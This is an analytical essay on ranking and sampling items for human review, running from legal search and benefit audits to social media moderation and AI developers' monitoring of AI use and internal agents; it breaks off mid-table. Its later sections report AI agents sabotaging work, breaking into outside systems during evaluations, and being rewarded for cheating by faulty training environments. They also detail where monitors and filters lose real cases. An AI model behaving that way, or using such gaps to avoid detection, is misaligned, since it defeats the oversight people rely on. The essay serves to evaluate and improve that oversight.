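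In *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence*, Schmidt, Sharma and colleagues (2025) drew gain curves for 16 collections in which people had already judged every record. Twelve came from horizon scans, which look for early signs of new medical technology in news, trial registries, funding calls and journals. The other four were published collections of journal articles. The ranker compared the meaning of each record with that of up to ten relevant ones, moved the most similar records to the top, and repeated this as simulated reviewers labelled more records.

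On average, reviewers would have found 85% of the relevant records after reading half of a collection and 96% after three-quarters. Schmidt and colleagues then added a conventional classifier and a language model that labeled each record "yes" or "no" based on written criteria. A "yes" added 1 to a similarity score between 0 and 1, so records with a "yes" generally moved ahead of the rest.

| Collection | Relevant records | Found after half, similarity only | Found after half, with classifier and language model |
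|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of AI technologies | 143 (8%) | 97% | 99% |
| Funding calls on women's health | 5 (0.7%) | 100% | 100% |
| News about quantum technology | 254 (20%) | 53% | 88% |
| Trials of rare and repurposed medicines | 143 (12%) | 55% | 53% |

Similarity ranking did hardly better than random order on the last two collections, but for different reasons. Many relevant articles about quantum technology were long and speculative, and the language model did much better on them. The medicine records held too little information. The analysts who first judged them had needed to consult other sources on rare diseases, so the language model could not make up for what was missing.

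Some harmful AI outputs may resemble the medicine records. For example, an agent's instruction to delete a folder looks the same whether or not the folder holds the only copy of someone's work. A better ranker would help with such cases only if it also received information from outside the transcript.

Schmidt and colleagues recommend plotting the gain curve during the review and reading every record if the curve drops to the diagonal. A team with a million AI outputs could plot the curve but couldn't read every output. If the curve dropped to the diagonal, the team would have to add information to the records or use random sampling instead.

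### Deciding when to stop

During a live review, nobody knows how many targets the collection contains. A flat gain curve may mean that reviewers have found nearly everything, or that the ranker is placing the remaining targets too low in the list for reviewers to reach them. In 2014, Cormack and Grossman left the question of when to stop to future research, and noted that in law the answer also depends on whether finding more documents would be worth the cost.

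Researchers have since proposed many *stopping rules*. Some end the review after a long run of irrelevant items, and others estimate the total number of targets from the pattern of finds. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

Reviewers have to read many extra records to be reasonably sure of high recall. Schmidt and colleagues tested CMH, a statistical rule that uses the order of relevant and irrelevant records to test whether reviewers have reached a chosen recall. They estimate that reviewers who knew exactly when they had reached 95% recall could have skipped about 65% of the records. Without that knowledge, reviewers using CMH could skip 20% on average. With its standard setting, CMH met the recall target on every collection. Looser settings let reviewers skip up to 32%, but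 recall fell slightly below the target in a few runs.

It is harder to decide when to stop reviewing if there are few relevant records, even when the ranking is excellent. The women's health collection had only five. A reviewer who had found all five could not rule out a sixth, which would put recall at 83%. If a sixth were equally likely to be anywhere among the unread records, the reviewer would have to read 95% of them to have a 95% chance of finding it.

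Lawyers often check a stopping decision with a random sample of the unread tail, called an *elusion test*. If the sample contains no targets, the 3/*n* bound limits how many the tail can hold. Let *F* be the number of targets found so far, *M* the number of unread items and *n* the size of the clean sample. With 95% confidence,

recall is at least *F* ÷ (*F* + 3*M*/*n*).

Suppose reviewers have read 20,000 of a million items, so *M* is 980,000, and a sample of 1,500 from the tail is clean. The tail could still hold up to 1,960 targets. That limit doesn't depend on how many targets the reviewers have found, so when targets are rare, the same clean sample is much weaker evidence that reviewers have found most of them.

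| Targets found so far | Recall guaranteed by a clean sample of 1,500 | Clean sample needed to guarantee 75% recall |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 80% | about 1,100 |
| 800 | 29% | about 11,000 |
| 80 | 4% | about 110,000 |

The test is also worse at exposing a bad review when targets are rarer. If reviewers had found 8,000 targets but recall was only 30%, about 18,700 would remain, and a sample of 1,500 would contain about 29 of them. If they had found 80 targets at the same recall, about 187 would remain, and three out of four such samples would contain none. If they had found 80 targets at 80% recall, 97% of samples would contain none, so a sample without targets would be weak evidence that the review was good. All these figures assume that reviewers recognise every target in the sample.

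Small audits work well when errors are common. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues, 2026), an automatic check screened measurements that software had copied from scientific papers. The researchers compared 112 accepted values from three papers with a hand-curated reference and found that 30 were defective.

A tail sample must also be random, or weighted for each item's chance of selection, to give an error rate. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes a system that gave low priority to 37,983 of 56,198 web pages. A check of 300 low-priority pages found possible problems on 100. The sample favoured risky pages, and a single language model judged them instead of people, so the result does not mean that a third of all low-priority pages had problems. It does show that low priority is a weak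 reason to assume a page needs no review.

### Risk scores and AI flags in food-benefit cases

In government case files, software can rank whole cases, flag possible errors inside them, or do both. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated all three for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefit costs if their wrong payments reach 6% of the money they issue. States can reduce errors by having experienced staff check cases before payment.

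The simulation used real government case audits and the errors they recorded. A risk model trained on cases from 2022 and 2023 ranked the 2024 cases by their chance of error. Chohlas-Wood simulated an AI tool's flags instead of running a tool on case files. He assumed that the tool would catch 80% of the errors visible in a file, and that 80% of its flags would be correct. Income that an applicant never reported leaves no trace in the file, so the tool could not flag it.

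| | Searching a case without flags | Checking an AI flag |
|---|---|---|
| Staff time | 10 minutes for each part of the case, such as earned income | 5 minutes per flag |
| Chance of correcting an error that is there | 50% | 80% |
| Errors within reach | All errors in the parts searched | Flagged errors only |

In the combined approach, staff first checked all the flags, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched the cases that had no flags. Of the 27 jurisdictions at or above the 6% threshold (26 states and Washington, D.C.), this brought 26 below it, compared with 25 using risk scores alone and 19 using flags alone. Where both the combined approach and risk scores alone succeeded, using risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much staff time.

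Much of that advantage follows from the assumptions. Someone who checks 12 flags an hour will correct about 7.7 errors (12 × 0.8 × 0.8). Someone who searches six parts of cases an hour, with a 50% success rate, will succeed in at most three, even if every part contains an error. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of these ordinary searches to 90%, the cost ratio fell from seven to 2.5.

Even when the scores showed exactly which cases had errors, risk-ordered review cost three times as much as the combined approach, because staff still had to search each case to find the error. A team reviewing long AI transcripts could face the same problem, since reviewers who know that a transcript contains harm still have to find it.

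Checking only the flags leaves every unflagged error in place. In Massachusetts, staff ran out of flags to check before the state's error rate fell below 6%. The combined approach had this problem to a lesser degree, because staff never searched flagged cases for other errors. Washington, D.C., needed to remove about 57% of its wrong payments by value, but the combined approach removed only 55%.

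Chohlas-Wood also tried having staff work down the risk ranking and search the unflagged parts of flagged cases too. All 27 jurisdictions then got below 6%, but most needed more staff time. People in the laboratory stopped early on their own after checking a cue, whereas staff here stopped because the main combined approach required it, and a manager can change a rule much more easily than a habit.

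The simulation gives staff fixed success rates, so it leaves out several effects seen in the laboratory, such as people trusting wrong flags and becoming less likely to notice errors when errors are rare. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that nobody has yet shown AI can flag these errors reliably.

Payment errors are also far more common than most harms in AI outputs, which is why checking flags takes little staff time per error found. Suppose one case in ten has an error and the tool performs as assumed, catching 80% of errors with 80% of its flags correct. It then wrongly flags about 2.2% of the cases without errors. If only one case in 10,000 had an error, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one flag in 280 would be correct. At five minutes per flag, staff would spend about 23 hours to find each error.

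## Ranking and sampling posts in social media moderation

Social media users publish billions of posts a day, and moderators, like reviewers of AI outputs, can read only a tiny fraction of them. Companies want to remove the worst posts quickly, which means having moderators read the posts that look dangerous. They also want to know how many harmful posts remain, and for that moderators must read some posts that look harmless, which leaves less time for the dangerous-looking ones.

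Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses both ranking and sampling. In *Hard Questions* (2018), the company compared its removals queue to triage in an emergency room, where the most critical patients go first. It also labels a sample to estimate how much harmful material people still see. Meta defines prevalence as the share of all views that go to posts that break its rules. This *view prevalence* suits a platform better than the share of posts that break the rules, because a post with a million views can do far more harm than one with ten.

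### Severity, spread and likelihood

Facebook's moderators used to read posts roughly in the order users reported them. Meta says they often spent too much time on minor or clearly harmless posts as a result. In *How We Review Content* (2020), the company announced that AI would instead rank posts by how severe the harm is, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. According to VentureBeat, the company ranks user reports and posts flagged by software in a single pool. Software may remove a post without human review if it rates a violation as nearly certain, so moderators mostly judge the doubtful cases.

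When the change took effect, The Business Standard reported that it was unclear how Facebook weighted the three factors. Makhijani, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *QUEST*, a paper by Facebook researchers, describe the general idea as *review value*, the harm that a review prevents relative to the reviewer's time. A simple version would be

review value = chance of violation × severity × expected further views ÷ review time.

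A post with a 1% chance of being a violation, a severity of 10, 100,000 expected views and a review time of two minutes has a review value of 0.01 × 10 × 100,000 ÷ 2, or 5,000. A post with a 50% chance, a severity of 2, 1,000 expected views and a review time of one minute has a value of 0.5 × 2 × 1,000 ÷ 1, or 1,000. Reviewers therefore read the first post before the second, although 99 out of 100 posts like it are harmless. This order may prevent the most harm, but reviewers would find more violations if they started with the posts most likely to be violations. Queue recall is therefore a poor measure of such a ranking unless it weights each violation by its severity and reach.

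The software has to forecast how many more views a post will get, and it has little to go on when the post is new. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) examines whether to wait for more information, using the example of a video whose popularity becomes clear after one period. Waiting helps the platform save its reviewers for videos that go viral, but people keep watching the video in the meantime. Reach matters less for a private chatbot answer, which usually has one reader, so a ranker for AI outputs would depend more on likelihood and severity.

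Makhijani and colleagues also tested a formula that favours certain topics:

priority = predicted views × max(1, *W* × *p*₁, *W* × *p*₂, *W* × *p*₃).

The three probabilities are the chances that a post concerns civic matters, health or COVID-19. With *W* set to 4, a post that is 90% likely to concern health ranks as if it had 3.6 times its predicted views. In simulations, this setting achieved at least half of the possible gain in coverage of the three topics, with a modest loss in coverage of widely seen posts overall. The loss is unavoidable with a fixed number of reviewers, since spending more time on these topics leaves less for other posts.

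A strict order can also leave a whole category unread. Makhijani and colleagues describe reserving a percentage of reviewer time for such a category. For some urgent reports, they tested a formula that raises a post's priority the longer it waits. This works much like the maximum wait in the Hamburg X-ray simulation.

### What the evidence on Meta's ranking covers

None of this shows how many more violations Facebook's reviewers found after 2020. The results in *QUEST* come from simulations, and the researchers disguised the figures in their graphs to protect company information. They explain that a live experiment would be difficult because reviewers work on several queues, so changing one queue affects the others.

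No independent test of Meta's ranking seems to be public, though outside experts have examined the company's statistics. Meta's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) describes an advisory group that assessed whether the published figures were accurate and meaningful. A later assessment, whose scope Meta (2022) published, covered controls on how the company collects, combines and reports its data.

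Individual appeals show that the ranking can leave reported violations unreviewed. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, considered a post with a photograph of a Syrian activist after a physical attack. A user had reported the post several times, but no human moderator had reviewed it. The Board's *Image of gender based violence* (2024) concludes that Meta may not be prioritising this type of violation. In another case, users reported a video of a captive of the Rapid Support Forces, a Sudanese paramilitary group. Meta did not prioritise the reports for human review and closed one user's appeal without reviewing it (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, 2024). The Board chooses which appeals to hear, so these cases can't show how often this happens.

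Since then, Meta has begun using AI to replace reviewers as well as to sort their queue. Meta (2026) announced in March that more advanced AI would take over more enforcement, while people would keep the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals from users with disabled accounts. Language models had already replaced about half of human review requests, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*, which cites the Financial Times. Meta planned to replace nine in ten for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

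Meta says that in early tests its new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that none of its review teams had caught. In November 2026, the company also said that the systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (Infobae, 2026) notes that these figures come from internal tests that nobody has independently verified. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Meta employees told the Guardian the systems often misunderstand nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Even if Meta's figures are right, they compare machine judgements with human ones, and don't show whether ranking gets more violations in front of human reviewers.

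### Counting what the ranking misses

A platform can't estimate what it misses from the posts it has caught. Of the hate speech that Facebook was acting on by 2021, its software found over 97% before any user reported it. The 97% leaves out every violation that neither software nor users found, so it doesn't measure recall. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) makes this point and recommends prevalence as the better measure. Precision also doesn't count violations that the company left up. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision of about 91% on Facebook, so roughly one enforcement action in 11 was a mistake.

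To estimate prevalence, a team has to label a sample of posts or views from the whole platform. It can oversample high-scored posts if it weights each post by the inverse of its chance of selection.

In an invented example, a platform has 10,000 high-scored posts and 990,000 low-scored ones. Reviewers label 1,000 from each group and find 200 violations among the high-scored posts and one among the low-scored ones. Each high-scored post had a one-in-ten chance of selection, so it represents ten posts. Each low-scored post represents 990. The estimated total is

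(200 × 10) + (1 × 990) = 2,990,

or about 0.3% of all posts. Without the weights, 201 violations in 2,000 posts would suggest a prevalence of 10%.

One more violation would add 990 to the estimate if it were found among the low-scored posts, compared with ten among the high-scored posts. Only one of the 201 violations found was in the low-scored group, so the 95% interval for the number of violations in that group is wide, from about 25 to 5,500. Almost all of the uncertainty in the estimate comes from this group.

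The best sample for an estimate is therefore very different from the best sample for finding violations. The table assumes true totals of 2,000 high-scored and 990 low-scored violations. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true total.

| How the team uses 2,000 readings | Violations found, on average | Standard error of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 high-scored posts | 400 | no estimate for low-scored posts |
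| 1,800 high-scored, 200 low-scored | 360 | about 2,200 |
| 1,000 high-scored, 1,000 low-scored | 201 | about 1,000 |
| 230 high-scored, 1,770 low-scored | 48 | about 790 |
| 2,000 random posts from the whole platform | 6 | about 1,220 |

Reviewers find more than 30 times as many violations with the equal split as with plain random sampling, but the standard error of the estimate is only about a fifth smaller. The estimate is most accurate when nearly nine-tenths of the readings go to low-scored posts.

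If a team puts 200 random low-scored posts into a ranked queue, it finds 40 fewer violations a day, or a tenth fewer. One day's random posts give a poor estimate of the daily total because they contain no violations four days out of five. If the team adds 200 new ones every day for a month and prevalence stays the same, the standard error for the average daily total falls from 2,200 to about 400. The team must record which posts it chose at random and how likely each was to be chosen, or it can't calculate the weights later.

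Hiding from reviewers which posts were chosen at random would also help. In a separate batch of low-scored posts, one in 1,000 would be a violation, and the laboratory evidence suggests that reviewers would miss many of the violations. In the mixed queue, about 18% of posts would be violations, so reviewers should be less reluctant to flag one.

### Daily measurement at Pinterest

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind at the image-sharing platform Pinterest. It has run every day for more than a year. Instead of two groups, the system gives each post its own chance of selection, in proportion to

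views^ν × (score^γ + ε).

The score is a model's estimate of risk, and ν and γ set how much views and the score, respectively, affect a post's chance of selection. With both at 1, doubling either the views or the score roughly doubles that chance. With γ at 0, the score has no effect. The small number ε keeps a post's chance above zero even if its score is almost zero. New posts without a score get the day's median score, so they can still be selected.

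A language model then labels each sampled post as a violation or not. The estimate is

view prevalence = sum of (views ÷ chance) for sampled violations ÷ sum of (views ÷ chance) for all sampled posts.

The score affects which posts enter the sample but never serves as a label, so a bad score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. When Pinterest changes the scoring model, its staff run the old and new versions side by side and check that the estimates agree.

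Using risk scores raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas, compared with sampling in proportion to views alone, which amounts to drawing random views. Dobi and colleagues give no production figure for the gain over drawing random posts. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so an 11.4-fold increase in violations can make the interval at most about 3.4 times narrower, and less if the weights vary a lot among violations.

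Even with this help, Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day for each of these areas, enough to detect weekly changes in prevalence of 5% to 6.5% relative to the average. Human review at that scale would be very expensive, and Dobi and colleagues say the language model reduces the cost per label by about 95%.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the model's labels. Before Pinterest uses a new measure, the model has to pass a test on posts labelled by policy experts. Afterwards, people check a random subset of each day's sample, and staff repeat the expert test with new posts. On the expert-labelled posts, the model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of the accuracy of Pinterest's human reviewers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was within about 0.5% of theirs.

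These results are encouraging, but they leave out the most important number for a rare harm, the model's false-alarm rate. If the labeller in the invented example wrongly flagged 1% of harmless posts, it would add about ten false violations to the low-scored sample. Each would count as 990, and the estimate would rise from 2,990 to about 13,000. A team that knows the labeller's hit rate and false-alarm rate can correct for this:

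true prevalence = (measured prevalence − false-alarm rate) ÷ (hit rate − false-alarm rate).

When prevalence is low, a small error in the estimated false-alarm rate can change the corrected total substantially. If the team believed the rate was 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected total would be about 4,000 instead of 2,990, assuming the labeller caught every violation. Pinterest prefers to monitor the error rates and leave its main figure uncorrected. A more practical option for a smaller team would be to have an expert recheck every flagged post in the low-scored sample, which is only about 11 posts in the example. The recheck can't recover violations that the labeller missed.

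Changes in human labelling can also shift a prevalence figure. On Instagram, the measured view prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to better reviewer training and changes in the review process. Labelling changes alone therefore seem to have raised the figure by about half.

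### Rankers that learn from their own selections

Moderation rankers also learn from reviewers' decisions. Meta says it uses every reviewer decision to train its technology, and it also trains its newer language models on past human decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. But reviewers mostly judge posts the ranker has selected. If the ranker gives a new kind of harm low scores, reviewers rarely see examples of it, so the next version gets little training data that would raise those scores.

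Suppose a platform gets a million posts a day, including 100 violations of a familiar kind and 100 of a new kind. The ranker puts 90 of the familiar ones and five of the new ones into the queue. If reviewers recognise all of them, the new kind makes up 5% of the labelled violations but half of the real ones. Training on these labels will mostly improve the ranker's handling of the familiar kind. The problem is worse if developers treat unread posts as harmless, because the ranker is then trained on 95 violations of the new kind mislabelled as harmless every day. Precision in the queue could stay high in both cases.

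Continuous active learning has the same structure, yet it worked well in the legal searches, where there were many relevant documents to learn from and the reviewer kept reading further down the list. Moderators review only the same number of posts each day, so a kind of harm that is first ranked below the cutoff can stay there.

Random sampling breaks the loop in principle, because it gives every kind of harm some chance of selection, but it produces training examples slowly. If reviewers checked 200 random posts a day from outside the queue, they would see one of the 95 missing violations about once every seven weeks. That example should prompt a targeted search for similar posts, which would find more of them than further random sampling.

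A platform can also choose some posts for review because its ranker is unsure about them. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes how Meta adjusts its scores with a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that balances choosing what looks best now against trying options it can learn from. This can help the system adapt to new trends, but it helps less when the ranker confidently scores a harmful post as safe, because the post then doesn't look worth reviewing. The method also assumes that reviewers judge the severity of each post correctly, but they sometimes miss violations.

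User reports may reveal kinds of harm that the ranker scores too low. They can't replace a sample, because Dobi and colleagues found only a weak correlation between prevalence and confirmed reports. Reports also lose much of their value if reviewers read only those that the same ranker selects, as happened with the photograph of the Syrian activist. A platform could avoid this by reserving part of its review budget for randomly chosen reports.

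## Routine monitoring of AI use and AI agents

Readers can usually report a harmful post on a social network, but often only the user sees a session with an AI system. AI developers therefore rely heavily on software to pick out the few sessions that people read. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described two such systems, one that looks for customers who misuse Claude and one that looks for misbehaviour by Claude when it works as an agent inside the company. The published figures on both are much more about the software than about the people who read what it selects.

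### Summarising everything a user does

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that can operate a computer. Someone who asks Claude to click a button may be testing a website or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores each interaction separately can't tell the two apart, because every click looks harmless.

Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues described Anthropic's solution, *hierarchical summarisation*, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (February 2025). It works in five steps:

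1. A language model summarises each interaction, which consists of a prompt and Claude's response. An interaction can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The summary has a few hundred, and records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result.
2. The model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on that user's activity. The report analyses possible harms and cites typical interactions.
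3. The model assigns a harm tier, using written definitions and examples of harmful behaviour for each tier.
4. Anthropic's staff use the tiers to decide which cases people review.
5. A reviewer reads the report on the user. If it seems to show a violation, the reviewer opens the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's prompts. Confirmed violations can lead to a warning or a ban.

The tier is a coarse salience score, and it usually applies to a user rather than a single output. The method is therefore likely to work better for repeated misuse, such as click farms, than for one grave act by an otherwise ordinary user. If a user has ten harmful interactions and each summary has a small, independent chance of leaving out the harm, at least one summary will almost certainly mention it. If only one of a user's 300 interactions is harmful, the harm has to appear in that interaction's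 summary and then again in the report on all 300.

The citations are cues, like the boxes on a mammogram, and a reviewer who checks only those may stop too soon. The random sample gives some protection, but if five of a user's 500 interactions were harmful and the report cited none of them, a random sample of 20 would have less than a 20% chance of including any of the five. The sample also comes only from users who already look suspicious, so it can't show how much harm remains among other users.

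### Harms that nobody listed

The summarising model receives a list of harms and an instruction to flag clearly harmful use that the list doesn't cover. In one case, the system flagged attempts to buy materials for explosives, which the list did not specifically include.

A classifier trained only on past violations might have missed this, whereas a language model can also use general knowledge of what is dangerous. But buying materials for explosives is an easy case because almost anyone would find it alarming. The example shows that the system can flag harms that aren't on its list, but not how often it does so or whether it would detect a harm that looks like routine work.

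Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour Sumers and colleagues had found in real use was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. They also saw Claude regularly refuse harmful requests, and concluded that the existing safeguards were largely effective. They may be right, but reviewers would also have found little if the system had given serious cases a low tier. Reviewing a random sample of low-tier users would help to show whether this had happened. Sumers and colleagues point out that having people read unflagged traffic is impractical at this scale and may invade users' privacy. Privacy is a real objection to sampling low-tier private conversations, but much less so for public posts.

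### What the quality check leaves out

Anthropic's staff tested the summaries by comparing them with the original interactions, which came from real use and from deliberate misuse attempts by the company's own testers. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge whether harm had occurred, and 98% complete enough. To count as accurate or complete enough, a summary needed one of the top two grades on a four-point scale, which allowed for minor flaws.

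These results are good for ordinary summaries, but they don't measure recall. If 2% of the summaries of a million interactions were seriously incomplete, that would be 20,000 summaries. If only 100 of the million interactions were harmful, the system could miss all of them and still reach 98%. That is an extreme case, and the raters did check some attempts at misuse, but Sumers and colleagues give no separate result for those.

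They also measured the precision and recall of the harm classification for users against reviewers' judgements and rewrote the instructions to improve the classification, but they did not publish the figures. Even high recall in that test would not establish high recall across all traffic, because reviewers who saw nothing wrong in a report did not open the interactions behind it. If the summary left out the harm, the reviewer probably missed it too.

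### A test with tasks known to be harmful

In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on cases where the right answer was known. They wrote 52 harmful computer tasks, such as disabling a firewall or leaking confidential data, and gave them to nine language models in a sealed test environment. Four language models acted as monitors. Each judged the agent after every step, and a single verdict of "malicious" counted as a detection.

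The monitors detected 77% of the harmful tasks on average. They detected about 93% of another 52 prompts that asked for ordinary harmful content, such as fake news. Computer tasks are probably harder to judge because the harm develops over several steps. Copying a folder of pictures, for example, could be a backup or a theft.

The monitors in the 77% result could read the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions. When they saw only the actions, they detected about 65%, although that figure excludes tasks where the agent refused at once and did nothing. More information didn't always help. One monitor correctly flagged an agent that overloaded a computer's processor and then shut the machine down, but when it could also read the agent's reasoning, it classified the actions as a legitimate stress test. A monitor can therefore misjudge an agent even with a complete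 record, and the same must be true with a complete summary.

Tian and colleagues also tried hierarchical summarisation with two of the monitors, on tasks carried out by Claude 4 Sonnet. It improved detection by up to 13%, with the larger gain for the newer monitor. That monitor had detected 40 of the 52 tasks without summaries. With them, it detected about five to seven more, depending on whether the 13% is relative or in percentage points, and still missed between five and seven.

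This is a worthwhile gain, but the test was small and did not suit the method particularly well. Each task was a single run of at most 15 steps, so there were no patterns across many sessions to find. Because every task was harmful, the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. No people reviewed the flags, so the result covers only the first stage of a review process.

### Watching agents inside the company

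Anthropic's staff use Claude agents to write software and do research, including AI safety research. The company worries that a model with harmful goals could use this access to tamper with experiments or plant weaknesses in code. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes how the company looked for such behaviour in Claude Code, its programming agent.

The employee using the agent is the first check. Claude Code usually asks the user to approve any command that isn't on their list of permitted ones. Anthropic considers this review weak, and thinks users probably become less cautious because the overwhelming majority of commands are harmless. This is close to the low-prevalence effect, here in people who read text at work. But it is Anthropic's explanation, not a measurement, and haste or trust in the agent could have the same result. Most users also let the agent make code changes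 without asking.

The second check is a supervisor model, which at the time was Claude Opus 4.5. For more than 90% of employees, it ran on at least 10% of the agent's code edits and commands. Each time it ran, it also examined the earlier actions in the session, so it covered more than a tenth of all actions. If each edit or command has an independent 10% chance of triggering a check, a session with 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one check.

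The supervisor raised about 10,000 flags a week. A smaller model removed common kinds of false alarm, and a summarising tool condensed the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 transcripts a week, or one for every 500 flags. Neither the supervisor nor employees found any action that would have contributed significantly to the kinds of sabotage Anthropic was worried about.

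Anthropic tested the supervisor on transcripts with known harmful behaviour.

| Test transcripts | Number | Flagged by the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attacks supplied by UK AISI | 37 | 100% |
| Attacks supplied by other outside researchers | 46 | 98% |
| Real sessions edited by hand to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

The edited real sessions probably resemble actual work most closely, but there are only five, so the 95% interval for recall is about 48% to 100%. The larger tests give tighter estimates for more artificial cases. All four tests measure only the first flag. Anthropic did not test the next filter, which could have discarded half of the real attacks without changing any figure in the table. It also did not report whether the researcher would have recognised an attack among the week's 20 transcripts.

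### From 20 transcripts a week to about 50

Anthropic extended the system during 2026. In April, its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reported that monitoring had improved since February but that the company had also found errors in its monitoring processes. The next full risk report, in August, gave more detail. The commentator thezvi (2026) reproduces a condensed version in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) lists the same sampling rates.

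| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share scored |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with reasoning from the most common agent software | Response | All |
| Other responses with reasoning and signs of tool use | Response | 5% |
| Possibly consequential actions in the most common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| A further sample of all traffic | Prompt and response | 0.02%, not consistently |

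Anything the first monitor flags goes to the second, which also reads the prompt. According to the blog post, the second monitor reads about half of the text from the main agent software at some point. Coverage was therefore wide where Anthropic expected the most risk and very thin elsewhere. The cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all fell in traffic sampled at 0.2%, according to the post.

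According to both accounts, researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. That is more than twice the February figure but still a tiny share of traffic, so finding rare harmful cases depends almost entirely on which transcripts reach the researchers. According to thezvi, the filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185. In two of Anthropic's tests, it also discarded most of the real cases that the first stage had flagged.

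The filter may be worth having even if it discards most of the real cases. Suppose the first stage raises 10,000 flags in a week and ten of them are real. If the filter discards six of the ten and cuts the 9,990 false alarms to 54, researchers have 58 transcripts left, four of them real. If they read 50 of these at random, they would see 3.4 real cases on average, compared with 0.05 if they read 50 of the original 10,000 flags at random. With the filter, they would see about 70 times as many real cases for the same amount of reading, but they could never see more than 40% of the real cases the first stage flagged.

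How much the lost cases matter depends on whether the filter loses them at random, as thezvi points out. If each harmful act had an independent one-in-three chance of reaching a researcher, an agent that misbehaved ten times would have a 98% chance of being noticed at least once. If the filter consistently misclassified one kind of harm as a common false alarm, it could discard all ten acts. The overall share of cases lost is the same either way, so a developer would have to check whether the discarded cases have something in common. Anthropic let a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, test the system for three weeks. The tester found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

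The monitors look for a fixed list of behaviours, such as sabotaging a task, seriously deceiving the user and trying to weaken security. thezvi would add anything the monitor can't explain, and would give every output a small chance of review, however harmless it looks. The first suggestion resembles the open-ended instruction in hierarchical summarisation, and the second is a random sample of the tail. Anthropic's 0.02% sample of all traffic partly meets the second suggestion, but a model scores that sample, so a harm the model doesn't recognise would still not reach a person.

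If researchers used five of their 50 weekly readings for random unflagged transcripts and found no harm in a full year, they could only put an upper bound of about 1.2% on the rate of harm. Those readings would be more useful for finding a common problem that nobody had thought to list.

### When people dismiss a correct flag

Human reviewers can misjudge correct flags. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) gives an example from the review of training environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises and earns rewards. Some environments are faulty and reward the model for cheating. Automated monitors flagged suspicious environments, but reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false alarms, and those faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

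By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for various problems. Faults were far more common than sabotage by an agent is likely to be, yet reviewers still dismissed some of them. Anthropic doesn't report how many, so the hit rate is unknown. Workload may have contributed, and earlier false alarms may also have led reviewers to expect more of them. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which makes sense if reviewers had been demanding too much evidence before accepting one.

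The same post reports that Anthropic has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. This became urgent after Claude models broke into outside systems during evaluations. The company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the evaluations had finished. Gaps in coverage can also be accidental. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how 133 million chats ran without those filters. Recall measured on monitored traffic doesn't account for harm in traffic that no monitor scores.

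### Following planted cases to the end

Before the August report came out, the AI governance research organisation GovAI concluded in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that outsiders couldn't judge from the published evidence how well these systems work overall. Anthropic had reported how often its monitor flagged planted attacks, but not how many of those attacks passed the later filters and reached a human reviewer. OpenAI, the only other company GovAI knew had published on the subject, reported that its monitor flagged every transcript its employees had flagged independently. GovAI notes that this result means little if employees notice only the obvious cases.

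The problem is one of multiplication. For an agent's harmful session,

end-to-end recall = share monitored × share flagged × share kept by the filter × share chosen for reading × hit rate.

Queue recall is the product of the first four shares. The table below shows 100 planted attacks passing through such a process. The 91% is Anthropic's February result for subtle attacks, and the other shares are invented.

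| Stage | Share that passes | Attacks left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A monitor scores the session | 50% | 50 |
| The monitor flags it | 91% | 46 |
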